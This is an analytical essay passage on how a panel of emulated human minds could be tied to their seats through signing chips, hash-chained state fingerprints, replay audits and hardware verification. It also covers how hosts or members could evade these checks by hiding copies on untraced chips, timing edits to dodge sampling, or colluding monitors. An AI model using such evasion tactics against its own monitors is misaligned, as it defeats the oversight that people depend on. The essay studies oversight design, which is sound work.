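It can do so with a digital signature, which uses a pair of linked numbers. One is a private key that produces signatures, and the other is a public key that anyone can use to check them. If Ada memorised her private key, every fork would duplicate it. The panel should instead keep the key in a separate chip, which signs messages but never releases the key itself. A vote then takes three steps:

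1. The chair sends Ada the motion with a random number that nobody has used before.
2. Ada decides, and the chip attached to her machine signs her vote together with that number.
3. The chair checks the signature against the public key in the registry and accepts one vote for each number.

The fresh number stops anyone from reusing an old vote. Somebody who steals Ada's saved state gets her memories and opinions but can't vote with them.

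The chip limits the seat to one vote, but two instances of Ada could still share it, with one attending on Mondays and the other on Thursdays. To prevent this, the chip should also sign a regular record of the mind attached to it, so that a switch would show up as a break in the record.

Chips also fail, and the member then needs a replacement key. A registrar who could issue one alone could take any seat, so the charter might require approval from the appointing authority and four other members. Douceur similarly notes that keys built into devices may stop Sybil attacks but still rely on the agency behind them. The approval rule would not address whether the chip itself can be trusted.

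### Fingerprints of a mind

The regular record can use the same kind of hash that locked in members' written statements before anyone released them. A hash of a saved state works as a fingerprint of the mind, and changing a single synapse would produce a completely different hash.

Suppose the host saves Ada's state every five subjective minutes, the interval that Hanson thinks emulations could afford. Let *S*ₙ be her state at the end of interval *n*, and *I*ₙ a log of everything that reached her during it. Each new fingerprint includes the one before:

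*h*ₙ = hash(*h*ₙ₋₁, *S*ₙ, *I*ₙ).

The chip signs *h*ₙ and sends it to the other six members at once. If the host later swaps an old state for a different one, the fingerprints for that interval and every later one no longer match. At 32 bytes each, a week's 2,016 fingerprints take about 65 kilobytes, so every colleague can keep a full set.

The chain shows that nobody has rewritten Ada's history since her colleagues received it, but the history could already have been false by then. Five minutes of ordinary conversation change her fingerprint as thoroughly as editing would, so nobody can tell learning from editing by looking at the fingerprints.

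### Replaying a sample

An inspector can tell them apart by replay. The inspector loads the state from the start of a five-minute interval, runs the registered program with the logged inputs, and compares the resulting fingerprint with the one Ada's chip signed. If somebody altered her during the interval, the fingerprints will differ.

The replay has to repeat every step exactly. Computers that add many numbers in parallel can round the total differently depending on the order of addition, and one different digit changes the whole fingerprint. The host has to fix that order, record the starting value of any random number generator, and log the exact step at which each sight, sound or message arrived. A stray hardware error would also produce a mismatch, so a failed replay does not prove that anyone cheated.

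Inspectors might replay only a random 5 percent of intervals, or about 100 a week for each member. They have to draw the sample after the fingerprints are in, or the host will know which intervals are safe to tamper with. If someone tampers with *m* intervals, the chance that at least one is in the sample is about

1 − 0.95ᵐ.

The chance of detection is 64 percent for twenty intervals and 95 percent for 59. But an edit needs only one interval. Once an engineer has removed Ada's ability to concede, every later interval is a correct computation that starts from the altered mind, so all of them will pass. The inspectors therefore have only a 5 percent chance of catching a single edit. Even if Ada would lose both her seat and the benefit of the edit when caught, she would gain on average from any edit worth more than one-nineteenth of the seat.

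The panel could afford to replay everything. Replaying a member's week would cost 168*c*, the same as running that member originally. Each interval has its own saved starting point, so 2,016 machines could replay all of Ada's week at once, in five minutes.

Even a full replay would miss some cheating. Suppose the host runs 100 copies of Ada through the same five minutes with slightly different inputs, keeps the most persuasive copy and submits only that copy's fingerprint. The replay would find nothing false in its history, because the copy did live through those minutes. The inspectors would have to detect the other 99 copies another way, perhaps from the host's electricity use. Requiring a fingerprint every five minutes at least limits each round of the search to five minutes of ordinary time, because the host has to choose a copy before the next fingerprint is due.

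### Who lives through the replay

To replay five minutes of Ada, an inspector has to run Ada for five minutes. If emulations are conscious, she presumably experiences those minutes, with no sign that they have happened before. Philosophers disagree about whether running exactly the same mental process twice produces two experiences or one. If it produces two, a 5 percent sample adds about 18 days of experience per member each year. The sample would sometimes include the five minutes in which she learned that her brother had died. The panel could let members exempt their worst moments, but anyone planning an edit could then avoid inspection by making it during one of those moments.

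Stopping a replay seems less troubling than deleting an ordinary copy. Deleting a helper after a day's work destroys her memories of that day, whereas the Ada in a successful replay has no thought that the Ada in the seat did not also have. This makes the harm smaller if the replayed minutes were pleasant, but does little to help her if they were unpleasant.

If an engineer altered Ada at 3:02, the replay will not match, because it produces Ada as she would have been at 3:05 without the alteration. This Ada is a new person with thoughts that nobody else has had, and she may have a better claim to the seat than the instance who holds it. The inspectors should save her state, so they cannot treat every replay as disposable.

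Replay also exposes everything a member saw and heard, and possibly what she thought. Inspectors could run the replay in a sealed machine that reports only whether the fingerprints match. That would protect Ben's privacy, but the replayed Ben would still go through the same experiences.

### When two instances claim one seat

Suppose Ada forks at noon on Tuesday, and by evening each instance says it is the member the authority appointed. Both remember the ceremony, and neither is lying.

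Theories of personal identity do not settle which instance should hold Ada's seat. If survival consists in continuing someone's memories and character, both instances continue Ada equally well, but they cannot both be one person, because they spent the afternoon apart. If it depends on continuing the same physical object, the instance on the old machine is Ada, but hosts may move emulations between machines routinely, and an operator could start both instances on new ones. Some philosophers hold that a person survives only if she has a single successor. On that view neither instance is Ada, and anyone could end Ben's membership by secretly copying him. Others think that identity is not what matters in survival, which may reassure both Adas but does not settle which of them votes on Thursday.

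A convention can settle which instance holds the seat, because a seat is an office and an office can pass by any agreed rule. A hereditary title goes to the twin born first, although nobody thinks she is more her parents' child than her sibling is. The panel might have a member name, before she forks, the instance that will keep the key. She could also leave the choice to a random draw after the fork, which would give her a selfish reason to make sure the loser is treated well. Either way, both instances would remember accepting the rule.

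Accidents need a rule as well. Suppose Ada's machine goes silent, the operators restore her from a state saved five minutes earlier, and the old machine then comes back online. The registry receives two fingerprints that extend the same earlier one, and both histories are genuine. Accepting whichever arrived first would favour the claimant with the better network connection. A cleaner rule would be that every authorised restoration cancels the old chip's key, so that the restored Ada holds the seat. If two claimants appear and nobody authorised a restoration, the panel could suspend the seat until the other members and the appointing authority decide. The panel should also suspend its deadlines, because otherwise a rival could silence Ada before a close vote by starting a copy of her.

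One kind of theft would pass all these checks. Suppose a thief pauses Ben, makes an exact copy, attaches the copy to Ben's chip and takes the original away. The copy descends from Ben's scan, nobody has altered him, and he alone uses the seat. His fingerprints continue the chain without a break. The panel loses nothing, since the copy will vote just as Ben would have. But the thief now holds a prisoner who remembers serving on the panel, and no record shows that the original is missing.

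### If brains hold states that nobody can copy

All of this assumes that exact copies of a person are possible. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) asks whether quantum mechanics limits how well an outsider could scan, copy and predict a human brain. One possible obstacle is that no physical process can perfectly copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state (the no-cloning theorem). Aaronson explores the idea that people's behaviour depends partly on physical facts that no outside observer could learn well enough even to assign probabilities to. He is sceptical of this idea and regards the question as unsolved. The idea would be wrong, he writes, if brains turned out to be as predictable as a digital computer with a random-number generator.

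If he were right, and if a machine could somehow take over those states from a living brain, sole use would be easy to prove. There could be only one complete Ada, so she could not fork, pack a vote or send exact copies of herself to lobby her colleagues. She would also have no backups, so the operators could not restore her after a hardware failure and the inspectors could not replay her.

The emulations in this panel, however, are ordinary software, which anyone with access can copy. A digital scan would leave out the uncopyable states. Ada could still be copied as easily as before, but her instances' descent from the original Ada would be in doubt. If the missing states helped make the original Ada who she was, none of her instances would be quite the person the authority chose, and the same would be true of her six colleagues.

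## Whether the rules can be enforced on the hardware

The panel's members run on somebody's computers, and so do the signing chips, fingerprints and replays that tie each mind to its seat. A limit on copies, speed or edits therefore works only if somebody can see what those computers are doing and stop violations. How hard that is depends mostly on who controls the computers.

### Four situations

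| Who controls the machines | Limit on copies | Equal speed | No unapproved edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest host runs everyone | The host starts only registered instances | The host's scheduler sets the pace | The host restricts and logs access to each mind |
| Members run their own machines | Extra copies cannot vote but can work in secret | The scheduler controls replies in meetings, but not the work behind them | Each machine needs a trusted chip, and inspectors need replays |
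| The host favours Ada | The host can leave her helpers off its records | The host can give her extra time or slow her colleagues | The host can edit her opponents as well as her |
| An outsider has a stolen scan of Ben | The thief can run as many copies as the hardware allows | Only the thief's budget limits speed | The thief can alter the copies freely |

An honest host can enforce the rules mostly through ordinary system administration. It starts seven instances, gives each one its share of the processors, and lets nobody change a member's state without the approvals in the charter. Companies already control who can change their payroll software in much the same way. An honest organisation can still employ a dishonest engineer, so the host should require two engineers, drawn at random, for any access to a mind. If one engineer in fifty would take a bribe from Ada, the chance that both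 would take it is about 1 in 2,500.

If Ada runs on her own machine, her colleagues see only the messages it sends. The shared scheduler still accepts one reply from her for each slice of a meeting, but it cannot measure how much work went into it. Her machine could run fifty copies of her through the same slice and send the best answer.

A host that favours Ada is worse for her colleagues, because they see the world through equipment that the host controls, including every clock. If the host ran them at 0.9 times human speed between meetings, they would lose nearly 17 of the week's 168 hours and might notice only that the week had felt short.

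An outsider with a stolen scan of Ben cannot vote without the chip that holds Ben's key. But the charter does not bind the outsider, and Ben may never learn of the theft.

Only the honest host can enforce the rules just by looking after its own machines. In the other cases, somebody has to find out what is running on a machine they do not control, so enforcement depends heavily on how easy a running mind is to detect.

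### How visible a hidden copy is

Nobody knows how much computing a human emulation needs, because nobody knows how much biological detail it has to include. Zanichelli and colleagues note that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave figures from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second. Within that range, a model of simple spiking neurons would need 10¹⁸, and one that also tracks the brain's metabolism would need 10²⁵.

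A high-end AI chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates a 10-megawatt site with about 10,000 such chips, so each chip accounts for roughly a kilowatt.

| What the emulation models | Operations per second | Chips at human speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 1 megawatt |
| Detailed electrical activity | 10²² | 10 million | 10 gigawatts |
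| Metabolism as well | 10²⁵ | 10 billion | 10 terawatts |

Nobody could build the machine in the last row today. The research organisation Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, and the machine's ten terawatts is about three times the world's average electricity output. Neither the panel nor a hidden copy could run at that level of detail today.

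Newer estimates are closer to the low end. Zanichelli and colleagues think a human emulation would need a large cluster, but no larger than the biggest ones AI companies have already built. The 2024 model from Fudan University used 14,000 chips and ran at 1/120 of real time. Zanichelli and colleagues add that updating each synapse only when a signal arrives could reduce the work by a few orders of magnitude.

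*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses a much lower figure, Joe Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second, which a single chip can perform. But Carlsmith was estimating the computation needed to match the brain's abilities in a brain-like way, and a system could match Ada's abilities without having her memories or values. His figure would matter here only if engineers learned to compress an emulation that far without changing the person.

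An emulation's memory is harder to reduce than its arithmetic. The lowest storage figure that Zanichelli and colleagues quote from the roadmap is 5 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 600 terabytes. That would fill the fast memory of nearly 8,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each, which fits the earlier estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 chips per emulation. On those figures, a copy running at human speed would draw at least 10 megawatts.

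Ada could use a smaller machine by running the copy slowly. At a thousandth of human speed, one chip could do the arithmetic for the spiking-neuron model. She would still have to store the 600 terabytes, but she could put them on about 20 large disks and load one part of the brain at a time, which would probably slow the copy further. Even without that delay, the copy would live through only ten minutes a week, too little to help Ada prepare for a meeting. But a patient thief could get answers to many questions from a stolen copy of Ben, which would live through nearly nine hours in a year.

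A stored copy uses no computing power, and twenty disks in a cupboard give off no heat. If a thief has encrypted them, nobody else can tell whether they hold an emulated person or other data.

Some breaches of the three rules would therefore be easier to see than others. If an emulation needs 10,000 chips at human speed, running Ada 100 times faster would take a million chips, about a twentieth of the world's stock, and draw a gigawatt of power. A helper copy at human speed would need a medium-sized data centre. An edit needs no extra hardware once the engineers have made it, because the altered Ada runs on the same machine.

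Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. A data centre differs from other buildings mainly in its cooling equipment. A building that housed only one copy running at human speed would be close to the 10-megawatt limit. Ada could also rent 10,000 chips in a known commercial data centre, and a satellite image would not show that she was using them.

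All these figures are for today's chips, but Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation is about twenty years away. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing speed has roughly tripled and memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of 1.6. Over twenty years, those trends would make chips 59,000 times as fast and give them 110 times the memory bandwidth. A copy that needs 10,000 chips today would then need about 90 if memory bandwidth were the bottleneck, and less than one if processing speed were.

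Such long extrapolations are unreliable, but if either result held, Ada could hide a copy in an ordinary office. Koopmanschap and Barten expect searches for hidden hardware to become intractable as sites shrink, because small sites look like ordinary buildings and there are many more buildings to check. Searches might therefore be easiest before anyone is able to make hidden copies.

### What hardware checks can establish

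Researchers who want to limit dangerous AI development face much the same problem, because they also need to know what other people's chips are doing. They published several detailed schemes in 2025 and 2026, most of which are still proposals.

Attestation is the most direct method. The chip reports a hash of the program it has started, signed with a key that the manufacturer built in, so Ben can check that a genuine chip is running the approved emulation program.

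But the attestation report covers only that chip, so Ada's machine can correctly attest that it is running one approved emulation while another machine runs her helpers. Researchers have also defeated commercial attestation systems, especially when they had physical possession of the machine, which a host always has.

To show that no other copies exist, the panel would need to account for all the hardware that could run one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) takes this approach to AI. A government or company declares its large-scale AI computing, and verifiers check that permitted activities account for all of it. The framework tracks computing because this seems less intrusive than tracking resources such as electricity or algorithms.

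*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors could count the chips at a declared site by their unique identifiers, look for signs of tampering, and compare the site's expected power use with its actual use. If a site with 10,000 declared chips should draw 10 megawatts and draws 12, it may hold 2,000 undeclared chips. But if its power use normally varies by 2 percent, 200 extra chips could go unnoticed, enough for Ada to run a copy at about a fiftieth of human speed if she finds room for its memory elsewhere. The power comparison also fails if the copy runs on declared chips in place of their assigned work.

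The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) requires continuous on-site checks of chip use, including measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If the checks cannot give enough assurance about some hardware, its owner must switch it off, and inspectors must keep confirming that it stays off. The draft compares this oversight to the American rule that meat producers cannot slaughter animals unless a government inspector is on site.

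While stopping an AI training run costs money, switching off the panel suspends seven people and prevents them from governing. If the ban was about to lapse, a failed inspection would therefore suit Ada as much as a stalled machine would.

Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors and only four include verification built into the chips, which suggests that the proposals' designers trust inspectors more. Koopmanschap and Barten think these methods could prevent misuse of the chips at monitored sites, if only because inspectors could shut down a whole site as a last resort. They also think inspectors could track new chips from the factory to the data centre, because a single company makes almost all advanced processors and only three make the high-speed memory that AI chips use.

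Existing chips are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It has identified the buildings that house only 15 percent, but it looked only for large sites. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. If a copy needs 10,000 chips, 300,000 untraced ones could run thirty copies of Ada. The analysis also leaves out consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors, which might be enough for a slow copy. It covers only technical feasibility, not whether governments would let inspectors in.

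### Inspectors who forget and joint monitoring teams

Bostrom and Shulman argue that society will need to govern what happens on any hardware able to house digital minds, including privately owned computers. One reason is to protect the minds. Someone with a private server could create people, imprison them, copy them against their will or kill them, and nobody outside would see it. They suggest something like the services that protect children from abuse. Such a service might also find a stolen Ben.

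An inspector with access to everything on a private computer would learn a lot of private information that has nothing to do with any crime. The proposed solution is to use a digital mind as the inspector. It would report only whether it had found a crime, then discard its memories of the inspection.

Such inspections might need little hardware. If an inspector needs as much hardware as the machine she inspects and spends an hour a month on each one, inspection would need only about 1/730 as much hardware as it covered, because a month has about 730 hours. But if Ada runs a copy for ten minutes before a vote, the chance that it overlaps with a monthly visit is only about one in 600. The inspector could look for the stored copy instead, but she could not recognise it if Ada had encrypted it. Bostrom and Shulman concede that cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

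Forgetting also makes an inspector worse at her job, because she can't notice a trend if Ada becomes slightly less candid between visits. She could leave notes in a sealed machine for her next visit, but somebody would have to guard them.

The members also have to trust whoever built the inspector. Bostrom and Shulman suggest publishing the inspector's source code so that everyone can check it, but Ada's engineers might hide a flaw that Ben's cannot find. Bostrom and Shulman discuss the same danger with "treaty bots", AI systems that would enforce agreements between rivals. One solution is for the less expert side to design the system and the more expert side to inspect it, but this fails if the less expert side cannot design a good enough one.

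Shulman imagines distrustful states, each governed by copies from a different lineage, that let joint teams of inspectors monitor their territory. Each team includes copies from every lineage, so each side has its own inspectors. An open-source program protects the team from tampering, and every member can inspect the incoming data. Each inspector has an independent way to raise the alarm. The inspectors' messages are short and public, which makes it hard to hide a code in them, and operators regularly return the inspectors to saved states so that they cannot take secrets back to their own side.

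A team for the panel would have seven monitors, one from each lineage. Suppose each has a 60 percent chance of noticing a particular breach. If Ada's monitor stays quiet to protect her, the other six will all miss it only 0.4 percent of the time, provided their mistakes are independent. But if each monitor raises a false alarm in 1 percent of weekly inspections, the panel will have three or four false alarms a year. Ada's monitor could raise extra ones deliberately whenever Ada wanted a delay. The plan also requires an extra copy of every member, so the limit on copying would need an exception from the start.

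Hanson is more doubtful. He thinks strong global coordination could regulate copying, but would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. He is writing about a whole economy of emulations, whereas the panel has only seven lineages, but inspectors would still have to search just as many machines because a copy of Ada could be on any large enough computer.

Emulated police could make the search feasible, and Shulman thinks enforcement might be difficult without them. He points out that copies of one trusted mind could watch every other resident of a country and enforce a liberal constitution or, in his words, "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

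Governments may also become less willing to protect emulated people on private servers. They respect their citizens' rights partly because citizens can strike, protest or rebel. People living on somebody else's server, including the panel's members, can do little of this, so their protection might weaken over time even if the law stayed the same.

### What enforcement gives the host

To limit copies, the host must be able to list and stop every instance. It must control the scheduler to keep speeds equal, and read each member's state to detect edits. A host with that much access can also copy, pause or alter anyone on the panel. This gives it more power than court guards, who could lock up a judge but could not change her opinion of a case and return her to work the same day.

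A host that wanted the ban lifted could edit four members, or leave their minds alone and falsify their evidence. Hanson expects emulations to agree to enter simulations they cannot distinguish from reality at the time. The panel's members could be in one without their consent, since everything they see and hear passes through the host.

The remedy is to divide control. Bostrom and Shulman argue that several stakeholders should always jointly supervise and control autonomous AI security forces, and the same could apply to the panel's host. The panel could also encrypt each saved state and split its key among seven custodians, so that any four of them, but no fewer, can unlock it.

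Suppose each custodian has an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least four of the seven are corrupt is about 0.3 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single custodian who holds the whole key. The panel also needs four custodians to restart a member after a failure. If each is independently unavailable 10 percent of the time, fewer than four will be available about 0.3 percent of the time. Requiring all seven would make theft nearly impossible, but the panel would be unable to restart a member 52 percent of the time because at least one custodian would be unavailable.

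The custodians would be less independent if they all used the same chip or owed their jobs to the same authority. At least four of them should be biological people or emulations run by other hosts, because the host could edit any custodians it ran until they agreed to unlock a state.

A split key protects only a mind in storage. The machine running a mind can normally read it, so whoever controls the machine can copy the mind. Cryptographers know how to compute on data that stays encrypted, but this takes far more computation. If it took 10,000 times as much, an emulation that needs 10,000 chips unencrypted would need 100 million, about five times the number of frontier AI chips that exist.

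Several hosts could instead each run part of Ben's brain, so that none of them had all of him. But Zanichelli and colleagues note that simulations typically update every neuron and synapse every 0.1 milliseconds. A signal in optical fibre travels about 20 kilometres in that time, so hosts that exchanged signals at every step would have to be within that distance of each other to run Ben at human speed. At a hundredth of human speed, they could be up to 2,000 kilometres apart. They might also be able to sit farther apart if they divided the brain along its long nerve fibres, where signals are slow anyway. Each host could still tamper with its own part.

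If edits are the main worry, three hosts could each run all of Ben and compare fingerprints. If one host was dishonest, the two honest ones would expose it, and Ben could carry on if one machine failed. But a thief would have three places to steal him from, and there might be three Bens living through the same day. The panel would have to decide whether it feared edits or theft more.

None of these arrangements stops a host from switching off the power. To recover from that, the panel would need a second host with recent encrypted copies of its members' states, preferably in a country where the first host has no influence.

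### When cheating pays

Because the panel will miss some breaches, it also has to make cheating a bad bet. Suppose a breach is worth *G* to Ada if she gets away with it. If the panel detects it, with probability *p*, she loses the gain and pays a penalty *L*. On average she receives

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*,

which is negative only if

*p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

The panel needs a detection rate above 50 percent if the gain equals the penalty, above 90 percent if the gain is nine times the penalty, and above 99 percent if it is 99 times the penalty.

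The panel can punish Ada only so much for breaking the rules, but what she can gain by breaking them grows with the panel's authority. Occasional spot checks might be enough for a panel that advises a university, but a panel that decides whether the world may use a dangerous technology needs near-certain detection.

As with replays, repeated inspections work better against a breach that lasts, such as a secret helper copy, than against a single edit.

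The formula also assumes that detection takes away the gain. If Ada's cheating gets the ban lifted and the technology spreads, the panel can't undo that when it finds out. She then receives *G* − *pL*, which is positive whenever *G* is larger than *L*, even if detection is certain. The inspectors therefore have to finish before the decision takes effect, which is another reason to delay decisions that are hard to reverse.

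The penalty may also mean little to Ada if her lineage treats deletion as routine. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that sanctions against self-sacrificing groups might have to target their goals or the people who created them. For example, the panel could announce that the ban will stay for another ten years if Ada's lineage cheats to get it lifted. But anyone who wanted to keep the ban would then have a reason to frame her, and the ban might remain after the technology had become safe.

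Staging opportunities to cheat could raise the odds of detection. Hanson expects emulations in unusual situations to suspect that they are in a simulation, and therefore to be especially loyal and reliable. If nine out of ten apparent chances to cheat are tests, and inspectors catch half of the real breaches, Ada has a 95 percent chance of being caught when she takes one. But members who are used to tests might also treat a real emergency as a test, and the host would get regular practice at deceiving them.

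More sensitive checks may accuse more innocent people. Suppose 1 percent of members cheat in a given year, and the checks catch 99 percent of them but also accuse 1 percent of the honest members. Half of the accused would then be innocent. That would be hard to accept if the penalty were permanent deletion, or even the loss of a seat.

The host is the hardest party to deter, because it could gain control of the whole panel and would be in a good position to hide the evidence. If heavier penalties are not enough, the appointing authority could reduce what the host could gain, for instance by requiring a human body outside the host's control to approve the panel's largest decisions. If that cut the gain from 99 times the penalty to nine times, the detection rate needed to deter the host would fall from 99 percent to 90 percent.
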